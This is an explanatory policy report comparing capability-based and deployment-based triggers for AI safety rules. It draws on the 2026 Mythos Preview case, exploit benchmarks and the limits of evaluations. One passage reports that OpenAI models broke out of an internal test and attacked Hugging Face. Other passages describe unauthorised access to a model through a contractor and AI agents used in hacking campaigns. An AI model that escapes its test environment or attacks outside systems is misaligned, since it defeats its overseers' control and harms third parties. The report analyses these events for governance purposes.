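# Capability-Based and Deployment-Based Triggers for AI Security and Safety Policy

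## What does it mean for a policy to be triggered by capability or by deployment?

Every rule for dangerous AI needs a trigger, the event or measurement that makes an obligation or restriction apply. A capability-based trigger is met when someone shows that a model can do a specified dangerous task, such as breaking into well-defended computer systems, even if no one outside the company that built the model uses it. A deployment-based trigger is met when the company releases the model or when its use reaches a set scale. The choice of trigger determines how early a rule takes effect and what evidence it requires.

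On 7 April 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. The model was exceptionally good at finding vulnerabilities (flaws in software) and writing exploits (working methods of using those flaws to break in or cause damage). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports the model's tests, attributes the decision largely to those skills. Anthropic's own staff had been using an early version since 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. More than 50 outside organisations also got access for defensive security work, under the programme described in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

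A rule that applied only at public release would have covered none of this. It would first have applied on 9 June, fifteen weeks after staff began using Mythos Preview. On that date, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards against hacking and sensitive biology questions. During those fifteen weeks, someone could have stolen Mythos Preview, a person with access could have misused it, or the model could have damaged the systems it ran on. Anthropic was concerned enough about such damage to hold a 24-hour internal review before letting staff use the model widely, which it had not done for any earlier model.

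### Five kinds of trigger

Policies can hang on five sorts of event, listed here in roughly the order in which they occur, with an example of each.

- Training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into building a model: a developer must notify the government of any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.
- Demonstrated capability: in an example from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a developer must add security, controls and monitoring if its model can meaningfully help novices make and use weapons of mass destruction.
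- Release: Anthropic publishes a system card with each major model release.
- Scale of use, with an example from outside AI: the EU's Digital Services Act places extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million users in the EU.
- Realised harm: a developer must suspend a service once investigators trace a serious attack to it.

Compute is the easiest of these to measure but the weakest evidence of danger. A developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, and more compute has tended to produce more capable models. But algorithms improve, so a compute threshold can miss a small dangerous model and catch a large harmless one. The *Issue Brief* on thresholds from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, recommends using compute at most as a first filter for deciding which models to examine more closely.

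Demonstrated capability is a more direct indicator of danger, and the Forum found it to be the most common threshold in company safety policies. But a capability test doesn't cover who will use the model, for what, or against which defences. In principle, a rule could use risk itself, meaning the estimated probability and size of a harm. Aviation regulators do this when they set an acceptable chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. They have good data and understand how aircraft fail. AI regulators lack both the data and the understanding for AI, so capability serves as a proxy for risk.

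Triggers based on scale of use rely on user numbers, which are hard to dispute, and for some harms the number of people exposed is what matters, but these triggers take effect late. The European Commission still uses the 45 million threshold, and applied it to WhatsApp's Channels feature in January 2026, according to its *Commission designates WhatsApp as Very Large Online Platform* (2026). ChatGPT's designation took longer. In October 2025 its search function already averaged 120.4 million monthly users in the EU, according to Agence Europe's *With its 120 million monthly users, ChatGPT could be included in platforms*. The Commission designated the service on 31 August 2026, when it had 159 million users, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*. OpenAI, ChatGPT's developer, then had four months to comply with duties that include assessing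 and reducing systemic risks, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces extra obligations under DSA* (2026). The compliance deadline therefore fell at the end of December 2026, fourteen months after the October count. The threshold was not responsible for all of the delay, since the Commission also had to settle whether a chatbot legally counts as a search engine. But even a prompt regulator would have acted only after tens of millions of people were using the product.

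### "If a model can do X, then safeguard Y must be in place"

Capability triggers in AI policy are usually conditional. If a model has capability X, its developer must have safeguards Y ready, and agrees to delay deployment or further development if it needs time to prepare them. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea and led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's safety policy, called this an if-then commitment, and capability X a tripwire, in a primer that the Carnegie Endowment published in September 2024.

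The idea was about a year old by then. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, had proposed it under another name in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), which asked each developer to state which observed capabilities would make it unsafe to continue, which protections it was relying on, how it would test, and whether it was prepared to pause. Anthropic published the first such policy the same month. In a statement for the UK's AI Safety Summit, it described each of its safety levels as having "an if-then structure". The phrase "if-then commitments" also appears in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023), a large group of AI researchers. The paper, published in final form in *Science* in May 2024, called on governments to adopt requirements that take effect automatically at capability milestones and relax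 if progress slows, and on companies to make their own binding commitments in the meantime.

Part of the appeal was political. Someone who expects dangerous AI next year and someone who thinks it is a fantasy can both accept the same conditional commitment, because it requires little beyond testing if the capability never arrives.

Karnofsky's worked example concerned chemical and biological weapons. Suppose a person has a college education, no relevant expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months. The tripwire is a model whose advice could give this person a substantial chance, say above 10%, of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The developer of such a model may offer it only in ways that reliably prevent even a determined user from getting such advice. The developer must also store the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, where a terrorist group would be highly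 unlikely to get them, because anyone with a copy can remove the model's refusals. A developer that cannot do this should not deploy the model, or even keep it.

Nobody can test conclusively whether a model has crossed this threshold, because that would mean making the weapon. Developers instead run easier tests and leave a buffer, acting when the results suggest that the model is near the threshold. In practice, a capability trigger therefore depends on a test result and someone's interpretation of it.

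Karnofsky (December 2024) proposed six tripwires in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*. He required that the potential damage be enormous, with a nontrivial chance of more than $100 billion in losses or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion. He also required that the safeguards be hard enough to need preparation, since an easy fix needs no elaborate commitment. Two of the six tripwires concerned hacking, and one of those, dramatically faster discovery of vulnerabilities and exploits, is close to what Anthropic reported in April 2026. Karnofsky was unsure that it belonged on the list, because software makers might use the same capability to find and patch their flaws first. His doubt was about the attacker-defender balance, which is whether a given capability, in given conditions, helps attackers or defenders more.

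Anthropic had its own if-then policy when it built Mythos Preview, but a footnote in the system card states that the decision to withhold the model did not stem from that policy's requirements. The company assessed four risks under the policy, and hacking was not among them: known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned models (models that act against their developers' intentions) and automated research. Anthropic instead made a judgement based on what the model could do, without needing a pre-set trigger. The episode is therefore hard to present as a success for capability triggers, which cover only the capabilities that somebody thought to write down.

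Capability thresholds can also be ambiguous. In February 2026, after two and a half years under its policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote that pre-set capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous" than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing was poor evidence that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available before they finished. The company kept its thresholds, took precautions in doubtful cases, and moved its most demanding safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more revisions by July.

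Karnofsky did not present the form as suitable for every risk. Harms that build up through many small incidents may be better handled by watching and reacting. If AI made fraud easier, for example, early cases might push banks to improve their detection before losses grew very large. A trigger based on use or harm would be enough in that case. In *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, METR's policy director, Chris Painter (2025), expected such triggers to become more important because models were passing the hard tests so quickly that developers would soon be unable to use test failures as proof of safety. He suggested that some future "ifs" might have to be based on usage measures or incident reports.

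### One model, seven dates

In a hypothetical case, a developer finishes training a model on 12 January. On 26 January, the model fails a safety test by finding an unknown vulnerability in widely used software and writing a working exploit. The developer's staff start using the model on 9 February. Twenty partner companies get access on 16 March, and the public gets access on 1 June. The millionth user signs up on 22 June. On 3 August, investigators trace a serious attack on a hospital network to the model.

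| Trigger | Fires on | What can still be done |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 12 January at the latest | Everything, but nobody yet knows whether the model is dangerous |
| Demonstrated capability | 26 January | Secure the weights, restrict staff use, warn software makers, postpone release |
| Release | 16 March or 1 June, depending on the definition | Add safeguards and monitoring; withdraw the model, unless the weights are public |
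| Scale of use | 22 June | Audit the service, tighten safeguards, close abusive accounts |
| Realised harm | 3 August | Investigate, repair the damage, prevent a repeat |

The capability trigger fires eighteen weeks before the model's public release. If a thief copies the weights on 20 February, only the compute and capability triggers will have fired early enough to prompt stronger security.

The two dates in the release row reflect the difficulty of defining "release". Anthropic wrote in one part of the Mythos Preview system card that it had decided to release the model to a small number of partners, and in another that the model "has not been released". Both uses of the word are reasonable, but a law would have to pick one. It would also have to specify whether internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it, counts.

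The table also assumes that the developer keeps control over who uses the model. This is not true of an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. If the invented company publishes the weights on 1 June, it cannot limit access after that day. A trigger at the millionth user could still prompt software makers to patch faster, but it could not take the model away from anyone.

If the safety test took place on 25 May instead of 26 January, the capability trigger would fire only one week before public release, after staff and partners had been using the model for months. It would then have almost no advantage over a release trigger. If the test were badly designed, the trigger might not fire at all. A capability rule therefore needs a second rule about when to test, which must depend on something the developer knows earlier, such as the compute used or the start of internal use.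 A compute threshold is crude, but it is useful for this purpose.

### What the trigger sets off

A trigger determines when a rule applies, and what the rule requires is a separate choice. Much of the alarm about capability triggers comes from people assuming they are bans. The failed test of 26 January could require the developer to run more tests, notify the government, guard the weights more closely, limit access to vetted users, or delay release. Only the last two keep the public from using the model, and neither has to be permanent. Anthropic first limited access to Mythos Preview, then released a public model of the same class nine weeks later.

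Different safeguards are also needed at different times. Under METR's original proposal, a developer would need strong protection against theft before building a model with weapons-related skills, and monitoring and restrictions on use before deploying it, even to its own staff. Painter describes the same division as a front door and a back door. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests protects the front door, while information security stops an intruder from taking the weights out of the back. The weights need protection as soon as they are worth stealing, whatever the release plans, so weight security fits naturally with a capability trigger. Safeguards against outside users can wait until those users are given access.

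For hacking, Karnofsky suggested an intensive study of how much the model would help attack and defence, before it was widely deployed or anything stronger was developed. If the trigger was instead that a model turned out to be very good at changing votes, he thought the best response might in some cases be to let everyone use it, because a ban would leave the tool to people willing to break the rules.

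The required response also affects whether developers honestly report reaching a threshold. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the 2026 rewrite, the research organisation GovAI recounts one argument for the change, which is that reaching a higher threshold under the old policy would have required very costly safeguards or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare that it had reached one. This incentive may be stronger for small developers. One person told Painter that meeting the proposed security requirements might mean halting a 30-person team's work and moving everyone to security. While developers grade their own tests, they have less reason to read a doubtful result as a pass if the rule first requires them to notify the government than if it first requires them to stop work.

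## Why can serious misuse come before widespread use?

The case for tying rules to deployment rests on how slowly people take up new technology. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) divided this process into stages. Invention produces a new method, such as the large language model, and innovation turns it into products. Adoption is a person's or organisation's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the spread of that use through the economy. In their view, AI transforms work and the economy only in the later stages, over decades, however quickly the models improve.

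Each stage has its own delays. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan listed several: a capable model may still be an unreliable product, users need time to learn, organisations have to change how they work, and laws and norms have to adjust. His historical example was factory electrification, where owners gained little from electric motors until they had redesigned their buildings and production lines around them. Self-driving cars took decades, partly because developers needed experience on real roads to improve them.

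The delays between invention and use are longest where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at software that predicts people's behaviour to inform serious decisions about them, for example in criminal justice and insurance. Most of it still used regression, a decades-old statistical technique, and they concluded that diffusion in these fields "lags decades behind innovation". Simple models remain in use there partly because they are easier to check beforehand. For the wider economy, they cited an August 2024 survey in which 40% of US adults had used generative AI, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

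Newer evidence fits this account less well. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) warns that US critical infrastructure is coming to depend on AI faster than operators can manage the risks. A newsletter post for intensive-care staff, *the deployment has already happened*, cites a trade-press count of roughly 250 AI tools at CommonSpirit Health, which runs more than 150 hospitals. Kaiser Permanente, another hospital group, uses AI scribes in 40 hospitals. These figures don't refute the claim about high-stakes decisions, because drafting a doctor's notes carries less risk than choosing a treatment. But "decades" now looks too long for hospitals as a whole. An online critique, *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), accepts much of the account of slow adoption but objects that it describes institutions, not the technology they are adopting.

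In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still expect capabilities to improve quickly while human and organisational change sets the pace of AI's effects on society. This view favours patience from lawmakers, because if harm arrives with use, regulators can watch use grow and write rules once they know what has gone wrong. According to a review on the legal-scholarship site Jotwell, the view implies that safety laws aimed at catastrophe would solve the wrong problems at this early stage.

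### Attackers can skip the slow stages

Kapoor and Narayanan base their forecast about jobs on the speed of AI's diffusion, but their view of misuse depends on the balance between attackers and defenders and on how well society prepares. They explained the difference in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, answering the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepted their view of jobs but thought AI's dangers justified limits on what companies may release. They replied that misuse needs a different argument because an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". They gave the early internet as a precedent. Worms caused billions of dollars in damage, and 15-year-olds brought down leading shopping sites and search engines, when many businesses had barely begun to use the web.

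Most of the delays on Narayanan's list hardly affect a criminal group. It has no procurement office, regulator or professional body to satisfy, and a small group can change how it works quickly. It can also tolerate unreliable tools. An extortion gang may still profit when 19 out of 20 attacks fail, because most failures do it little harm, whereas a hospital could not use a diagnostic model with that failure rate. Defenders are in a position closer to the hospital's. According to *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, an analysis from the think tank IAPS, attackers have stronger incentives to automate than defenders do, and fewer barriers.

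The right trigger depends on the type of risk. Which policy it should trigger is a separate question. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that misuse can come before widespread use, but they still prefer investing in resilience to restricting models.

### A simple model of adopters and attackers

Two short formulas show the difference.

- Benefit = number of adopters × benefit per adopter
- Misuse harm = capable attackers with access × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

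The number of adopters does not appear in the second formula. Suppose, for example, that 10 million organisations could eventually use a model and each would gain $10,000 a year from it. Fifty groups worldwide have the intent and skill to use it in attacks. Each group with access makes 20 attempts a year, one attempt in 20 succeeds, and each success does $20 million of damage. A group with access therefore causes an average of $20 million of damage a year. These numbers and those in the table are invented.

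| Stage | Adopters | Share of potential adopters | Benefit per year | Attackers with access | Misuse harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | 0 | 0% | $0 | 2 | $40 million |
| Limited access for partners | 50 | 0.0005% | $500,000 | 5 | $100 million |
| Two months after public release | 50,000 | 0.5% | $500 million | 45 | $900 million |
| Ten years after public release | 5 million | 50% | $50 billion | 50 | $1 billion |

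Two months after release, adoption is at 0.5% and the benefits are a hundredth of what they will be in ten years, but misuse harm has already reached 90% of its maximum. A rule triggered when even 1% of potential adopters had the model would take effect after nearly every attacker had it.

The example supports triggers based on release much more strongly. The number of attackers jumps from five to 45 when the public gets access, so a rule that applied just before that point could still prevent most of the harm. The case for acting earlier depends partly on how long safeguards take to prepare and partly on who the first five attackers are, which the averages don't show. Suppose one of them is a state agency that makes 20 attempts a year, succeeds in half of them, and does $200 million of damage with each success. It would cause $2 billion of damage a year, and about 70% of the maximum harm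 would then be possible before public release.

The table also holds the chance of success constant. If defenders used the same model to repair their systems and halved that chance within ten years, harm in the last row would fall to $500 million even though all 50 attackers had access. Misuse would then peak early and decline as adoption spread.

### How a few people get a capability early

The best-documented route is through a partner or supplier. On 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a handful of people in a private Discord chat gained access to it with help from a member who worked for an Anthropic contractor. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays Bloomberg's report that they still had access two weeks later. Anthropic said it was investigating a claim of access through a vendor's systems, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's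 Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). David Lindner, security chief at the software firm Contrast Security, called such a leak "bound to happen" because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. He also inferred, without offering direct evidence, that China must already have the model.

An early customer may use a model for attacks before the public can use anything comparable from the same developer. On 5 June, Ferreira (2026), in *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*, relayed a report that the National Security Agency, the US electronic-intelligence service, was using the model offensively, with about half a dozen Anthropic engineers working inside the agency. Anthropic released a public model of the same class four days later. CISA, the US civilian cyberdefence agency, got full access to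 Mythos Preview only around 10 June, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*. Later that month, parts of the NSA lost access to a newer model, Mythos 5, after the White House imposed limits, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*. Americans and the agency's targets would probably disagree about whether its operations are misuse.

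A state could also develop the capability itself. There is little public evidence of this, as one would expect of secret programmes. The nearest case is the hacking of Taiwan's government in July 2026. *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* (2026) reports that, over four days, AI agents mapped 21 government systems, broke into 85 accounts and took 2,500 personnel records. Experts suspect hackers from China, but neither Taiwan nor Dream, the Israeli firm that discovered the attack, would confirm its origin. The attackers built their system from open-source agents, so if a state was responsible, it did not need a secret model. The attackers in a campaign that Anthropic reported in autumn 2025 did not need one either. They used Claude Code, Anthropic's publicly available programming tool, in what Booz Allen Hamilton's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes as the first large-scale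 cyber espionage conducted almost entirely by AI.

Stolen weights would be worse than any of these, because the developer could not cut off the thief's access. No leading developer seems to have publicly confirmed such a theft. The closest thing is distillation, in which a rival trains a cheaper model on a stronger model's answers. US companies have warned the authorities about it (Martindale, 2026, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*). Companies may fairly easily stop direct attempts, but stopping a rival from buying other people's conversations with the model is harder. Distillation copies only part of a model's ability, though, and it works only if somebody can already use the original, so it will usually follow release.

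The Taiwan attack and the 2025 espionage campaign are good evidence that a few attackers can misuse AI before the rest of the economy adopts it. However, both groups used tools that were already public, so a release trigger would have applied in time. The evidence for early access is weaker. It comes from the Discord group, whose members apparently attacked nobody, and from a news report about an intelligence agency. A model can also do damage when its developer is the only user. *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how OpenAI's models broke out of an internal test in July 2026 and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face.

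### Can attackers use what they have?

The harm formula multiplies four numbers, so if any of them is close to zero, the harm is too. The argument for early triggers assumes that people who get a capability can use it. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeded instead of one in 20, the 45 attackers in the invented example would cause $18 million of damage a year, not $900 million. That would make it hard to justify withholding a model worth billions to its users.

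Not everyone with access to a capable model uses it for attacks. Reuters reports that a Discord group used Mythos Preview regularly for two weeks, but not for cybersecurity. AsiaOne's *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (2026) reports that, according to Taiwan's digital ministry, the affected bodies successfully "handled" the incident. A government has reasons to play down a breach, and the loss of 2,500 personnel records is a real harm, but it is far from catastrophic. The ministry also said the attack combined conventional hacking with AI agents. This is hard to reconcile with experts' description of the attack as fully autonomous, and suggests that the hackers' skill still mattered.

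Scholars of cyber conflict had long warned against overrating cyberattacks. An article in War on the Rocks, a national-security publication, gives their reasons: attackers succeed because defences are badly managed, not because they have a built-in advantage; hacking rarely produces decisive political results; and the difficulty of tracing attacks constrains attackers as well as defenders. Its author thinks that none of this holds after Mythos, partly because an attacking model needs to find only one exploit, and expects that even heavy spending on defensive AI will not close the gap between attackers and defenders in the near future. The Taiwan attack fits the older view of political results better, but it is weak evidence about Mythos because the attackers used open-source agents and may have had nothing as capable.

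The assumption is even weaker for biological weapons because, as Kapoor and Narayanan point out, an attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill. But a single successful attack could do far more damage than a typical cyberattack, so a low chance of success does not make the risk small.

Doubts about whether attackers can use a capability are a much stronger reason to avoid burdensome responses, such as withholding a model from the public, than to avoid warning software makers or running more tests. Those steps are less burdensome, and they help most before an attack.

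### Harms that grow with use

Many other harms depend on how widely a model is adopted, and a capability test is a poor guide to these. Narayanan matches each stage of the process with a different kind of measurement. Benchmarks measure what a model can do, uplift studies measure how much a product helps its users, surveys track early adoption, and economic indicators show how society adapts. A test before release covers only the first stage. It might show that a model can do most of a bookkeeper's tasks, but it cannot show whether firms will then dismiss their bookkeepers, retrain them or take on more clients.

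The risk from depending on one provider also grows with adoption, even if the model itself doesn't change. A model's failure affects one town if a single water company relies on it, but the same failure affects 500 utilities at once if they all rely on that model. The danger that Pendleton and colleagues see in infrastructure is of this kind, and a regulator could track it by counting how many operators depend on each model.

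Predictions about social harm have been poor in both directions. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, notes that AI companions and the effects of sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter and agree with its user, surprised most observers. Widely predicted harms, such as the use of AI to manipulate elections, had not materialised when the guide appeared. A developer can test before release how persuasive a model is, or how readily it flatters. These tests do not predict how many lonely people will talk to the model for hours every night, or how they will be after six months. For persuasion, the size of the audience matters more than the number of users, since one campaign can reach millions.

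These harms also tend to come a little at a time, which suits the watch-and-react approach that Karnofsky suggested for fraud, itself a form of misuse. The people behind the first hundred complaints about a companion app are harmed, but a regulator can learn from those complaints what to fix before millions more people use the app.

Risks can also be divided by how new they are. In The Regulatory Review's *Focusing AI Governance on Qualitative Capability Leaps*, the legal scholar Kevin Frazier proposes that Congress concentrate on capabilities that create new threats, such as help with designing pathogens, and leave what he calls "boring AI", such as tutoring and scheduling software, to existing law. His approach gives much the same answers as the attacker model for bioweapons and office software, but it is less helpful for companion chatbots, which arguably cause a new kind of harm through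 ordinary use. Frazier finds privacy hard to place because companies have always collected data, but AI can now infer an illness or a pregnancy that a person never disclosed. What makes a harm grow is a more useful basis for choosing a trigger, and the table below uses it.

| Type of harm | What its size mainly depends on | Trigger that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Major cyberattack | A few skilled attackers and the state of defences | Demonstrated capability |
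| Biological attack | A few attackers who also have materials and laboratory skill | Demonstrated capability |
| Theft of a dangerous model | How useful the weights are to a thief | Demonstrated capability, before wide internal use |
| Routine fraud | Many attempts with a small loss each | Realised harm, through incident reports |
| Job loss | How many employers reorganise work around AI | Scale of use |
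| Dependence on one provider | How many essential services rely on the same model | Scale of use, counted by sector |
| Mass persuasion | The size of the audience | Scale of use, counted by people reached |
| Everyday harm to consumers | The number of users and the time they spend | Release for basic checks, then scale of use and incident reports |

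## How is a dangerous capability demonstrated?

Tests of hacking ability measure two separate skills, finding vulnerabilities and exploiting them. An attacker needs both, but a defender can do a great deal just by finding vulnerabilities, because a software maker can usually repair a flaw without knowing how to exploit it.

Many flaws never lead to an exploit. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw that Mythos Preview found in FFmpeg, a library that nearly every major video service uses. It had survived 16 years of human review and automated testing, but the researchers, who work at Anthropic, thought it would be hard to exploit. The model also found a flaw in software that keeps cloud customers' programs apart, but failed to turn it into a working exploit. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng,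 Lucas and colleagues, 2026) points out that even a proof of concept, which demonstrates that a flaw is real and reachable, may be of no use to an attacker.

A rule that applied to models with "advanced hacking skills" would therefore be ambiguous. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic was already selling to the public, found serious flaws in almost all the code the company had it examine, but it hardly ever wrote a working exploit by itself. It would have met a threshold for finding flaws and fallen far short of one for exploiting them.

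### What Anthropic tested in April 2026

Researchers put a program and its source code in an isolated environment, gave the model a short instruction to find a vulnerability, and let it work alone. A second copy of the model then filtered out trivial reports. Anthropic had used the same set-up with earlier models, so most of the improvement probably came from the model rather than better tools.

The most quoted result concerns the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 had found a set of flaws in Firefox 147. Mozilla, the browser's developer, fixed them all in the next version. When Anthropic asked Opus 4.6 to exploit the flaws, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and gained partial control in another 29 attempts. Several of the successful attempts may have exploited the same flaw.

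The Firefox test left out the browser's layered defences, including the process sandbox that limits the damage a malicious web page can do, so the 181 exploits would not have worked unmodified against an ordinary user's browser. This weakens the count as evidence more than it weakens the conclusion, because Mythos Preview separately wrote a browser exploit that got past the sandboxes.

In another test, the models had to find the flaws as well. Anthropic ran each model once on each of about 7,000 entry points in roughly 1,000 open-source projects and graded the worst crash it caused from 1 (basic) to 5 (full control of the program). Opus 4.6 and a smaller model, Sonnet 4.6, each reached level 3 once and never went higher. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at levels 1 and 2 and a handful at levels 3 and 4. It also took full control (level 5) of ten fully patched targets, or about one for every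 700 entry points.

Anthropic also reported thousands more vulnerabilities that it believed were of high or critical severity. Its evidence was a sample of 198 reports that outside contractors had checked by hand. The contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases and were within one level of it in 98%. The sample was probably not random, since Anthropic sent the contractors its most serious findings first. Outsiders could check very little of this in April, because software makers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the flaws and Anthropic would not describe the unpatched ones. It published digital fingerprints of some reports so it could later prove that it had the reports at the time.

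Better public evidence came in May, when Cheng and colleagues published results from two new university-led benchmarks. Both give the model known flaws and test only whether it can exploit them. ExploitBench uses 41 flaws in V8, the engine that runs web-page code in Google Chrome, and allows the model 300 turns per attempt. ExploitGym uses 898 flaws in a wider range of software and allows two hours. Anthropic ran its own models on both, and the ExploitBench researchers then verified the results.

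| Test | Measure of success | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox 147 | Working exploits | 2 in several hundred attempts | 181 | Browser sandbox and other layers left out |
| Open-source projects | Full control, out of about 7,000 entry points | 0 | 10 | Targets fully patched |
| ExploitBench | Full control of the engine, out of 41 flaws | 0 | 21 | V8's own sandbox left on |
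| ExploitGym | Unauthorised code run, out of 898 flaws | 15 | 157 | Standard protections switched off |

Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview specifically for these hacking skills, which came with general improvements in programming, reasoning and working independently. A developer can therefore cross a hacking threshold without intending to, which is a reason to test every major model, not only those built for security work.

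### Was it hype?

Some sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model that was already publicly available, matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks and had caused no catastrophe since its launch. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, is the most thorough attempt to settle the dispute. It combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure exploit development, into one index and compares each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months).

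The sceptics saw little difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 partly because some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview. That version was close to GPT-5.5, but partners received a stronger one in April. Many of the older benchmarks were also too easy for both models to show a difference. The gap became clear on ExploitBench, ExploitGym and the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network attacks.

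It is harder to say whether Mythos Preview was also much better at finding flaws. No public benchmark of that skill was still difficult enough to compare the best models, so Epoch AI counted the serious vulnerabilities that 21 large organisations had disclosed. The count was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. In June it reached about 1,300, roughly 3.5 times the highest monthly figure before Mythos (Emberson, 2026, *Disclosed CVEs*).

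However, spending rose at the same time. Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and OpenAI was also running a defensive programme. A company that ran an older model ten times as often would also have found more flaws. Nobody can determine from disclosure counts how much of the increase came from better models and how much from higher spending. That would require comparing old and new models on the same unexamined code with the same budget.

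According to Epoch AI, the security start-up AISLE claims that even some small open-weight models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased. If so, understanding such flaws is not a rare ability, and defenders could have started searching with cheap models earlier. But the claim concerns recognition, and recognising a flaw in a selected passage is much easier than finding it among millions of lines of code. In *Will It Mythos?* (2026), on the blog I've done some things, a programmer who suspected hype built a small benchmark to test whether models can find bugs without help. It uses nine bugs that Mythos found, all of which several models can identify when told where to look and what to look for.

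The strongest evidence against a leap in capability comes from curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Its maintainers had reportedly checked it with several AI tools before Mythos Preview examined it. The model found one low-severity vulnerability and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that it was better at finding problems than earlier tools. The result indicates that older tools had found nearly everything in curl that Mythos Preview could find. However, curl is only one program, and an unusually clean one, and the result does not show how quickly or cheaply each tool would have searched code that nobody had examined before.

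Epoch AI concluded that the advance in exploit development was real and large, and that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws. It thought Mythos Preview's practical advantage in finding them was that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws mattered. That can still help a maintainer with only a few free hours a week a great deal. But the number of flaws found is a bad measure for a policy trigger, because a developer can raise or lower it by changing the search budget. The exploit tests distinguished Mythos Preview from its predecessor much more clearly.

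### Why a test can be wrong

A model that passes a test can do at least that task under those conditions, but one that fails may still be able to do it with better tools, more computing time or another attempt. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute therefore describe test results as lower bounds on capability. In their example, from an earlier generation of AI, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the vulnerabilities of a common type. With better software around it, the same model exploited 71% in one attempt each, and all of them when allowed several attempts.

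The effect of repeated attempts is easy to underestimate. If a model has a 2% chance of writing a working exploit on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.98ⁿ.

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success | Cost at $20 per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | $20 |
| 10 | 18% | $200 |
| 50 | 64% | $1,000 |
| 200 | 98% | $4,000 |

The price is realistic, since Anthropic paid under $20,000 for a thousand runs of Mythos Preview on the operating system OpenBSD, which uncovered a 27-year-old flaw. A tester who reported only the success rate for a single attempt would make this model look almost harmless, even though a criminal group with $4,000 would very probably get an exploit from it.

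A model tends to repeat its mistakes, so real attempts at a task are not fully independent. An average success rate of 2% over 100 tasks could mean that a model has a 2% chance on every task, or that it always solves two tasks and never solves the other 98. With 200 attempts at each task, the first kind of model would solve about 98 tasks at least once, while the second would still solve only two. Testers can tell these models apart only by repeating each task many times.

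Repeated attempts help only someone who can recognise a success. An attacker can usually test an exploit on a private copy of the target. A person with 50 AI-written laboratory plans has to run the experiments to learn which would work, so extra attempts help less in biology.

Budget and tools can improve capability from outside the model. In *Position*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), from Google DeepMind and GovAI, call such improvements non-model gains and describe three kinds.

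- Inference gain comes from spending more computing power while the model works. With one such technique, a small open-weight model performed about as well as OpenAI's larger o3-mini.
- Systems gain comes from the software around the model. Google's Big Sleep, which combined a language model with tools such as a debugger, was the first AI agent of its kind to discover a previously unknown vulnerability.
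- Asset gain comes from restricted resources that the developer's testers don't have, such as a government's store of undisclosed vulnerabilities.

These gains are a problem for any rule that relies on one test before release. Outsiders can keep improving their tools after release, at a tiny fraction of the cost of training a model, and anyone can copy a good method once it is published. A model that was below the threshold at release may therefore cross it months later, even if its developer has changed nothing.

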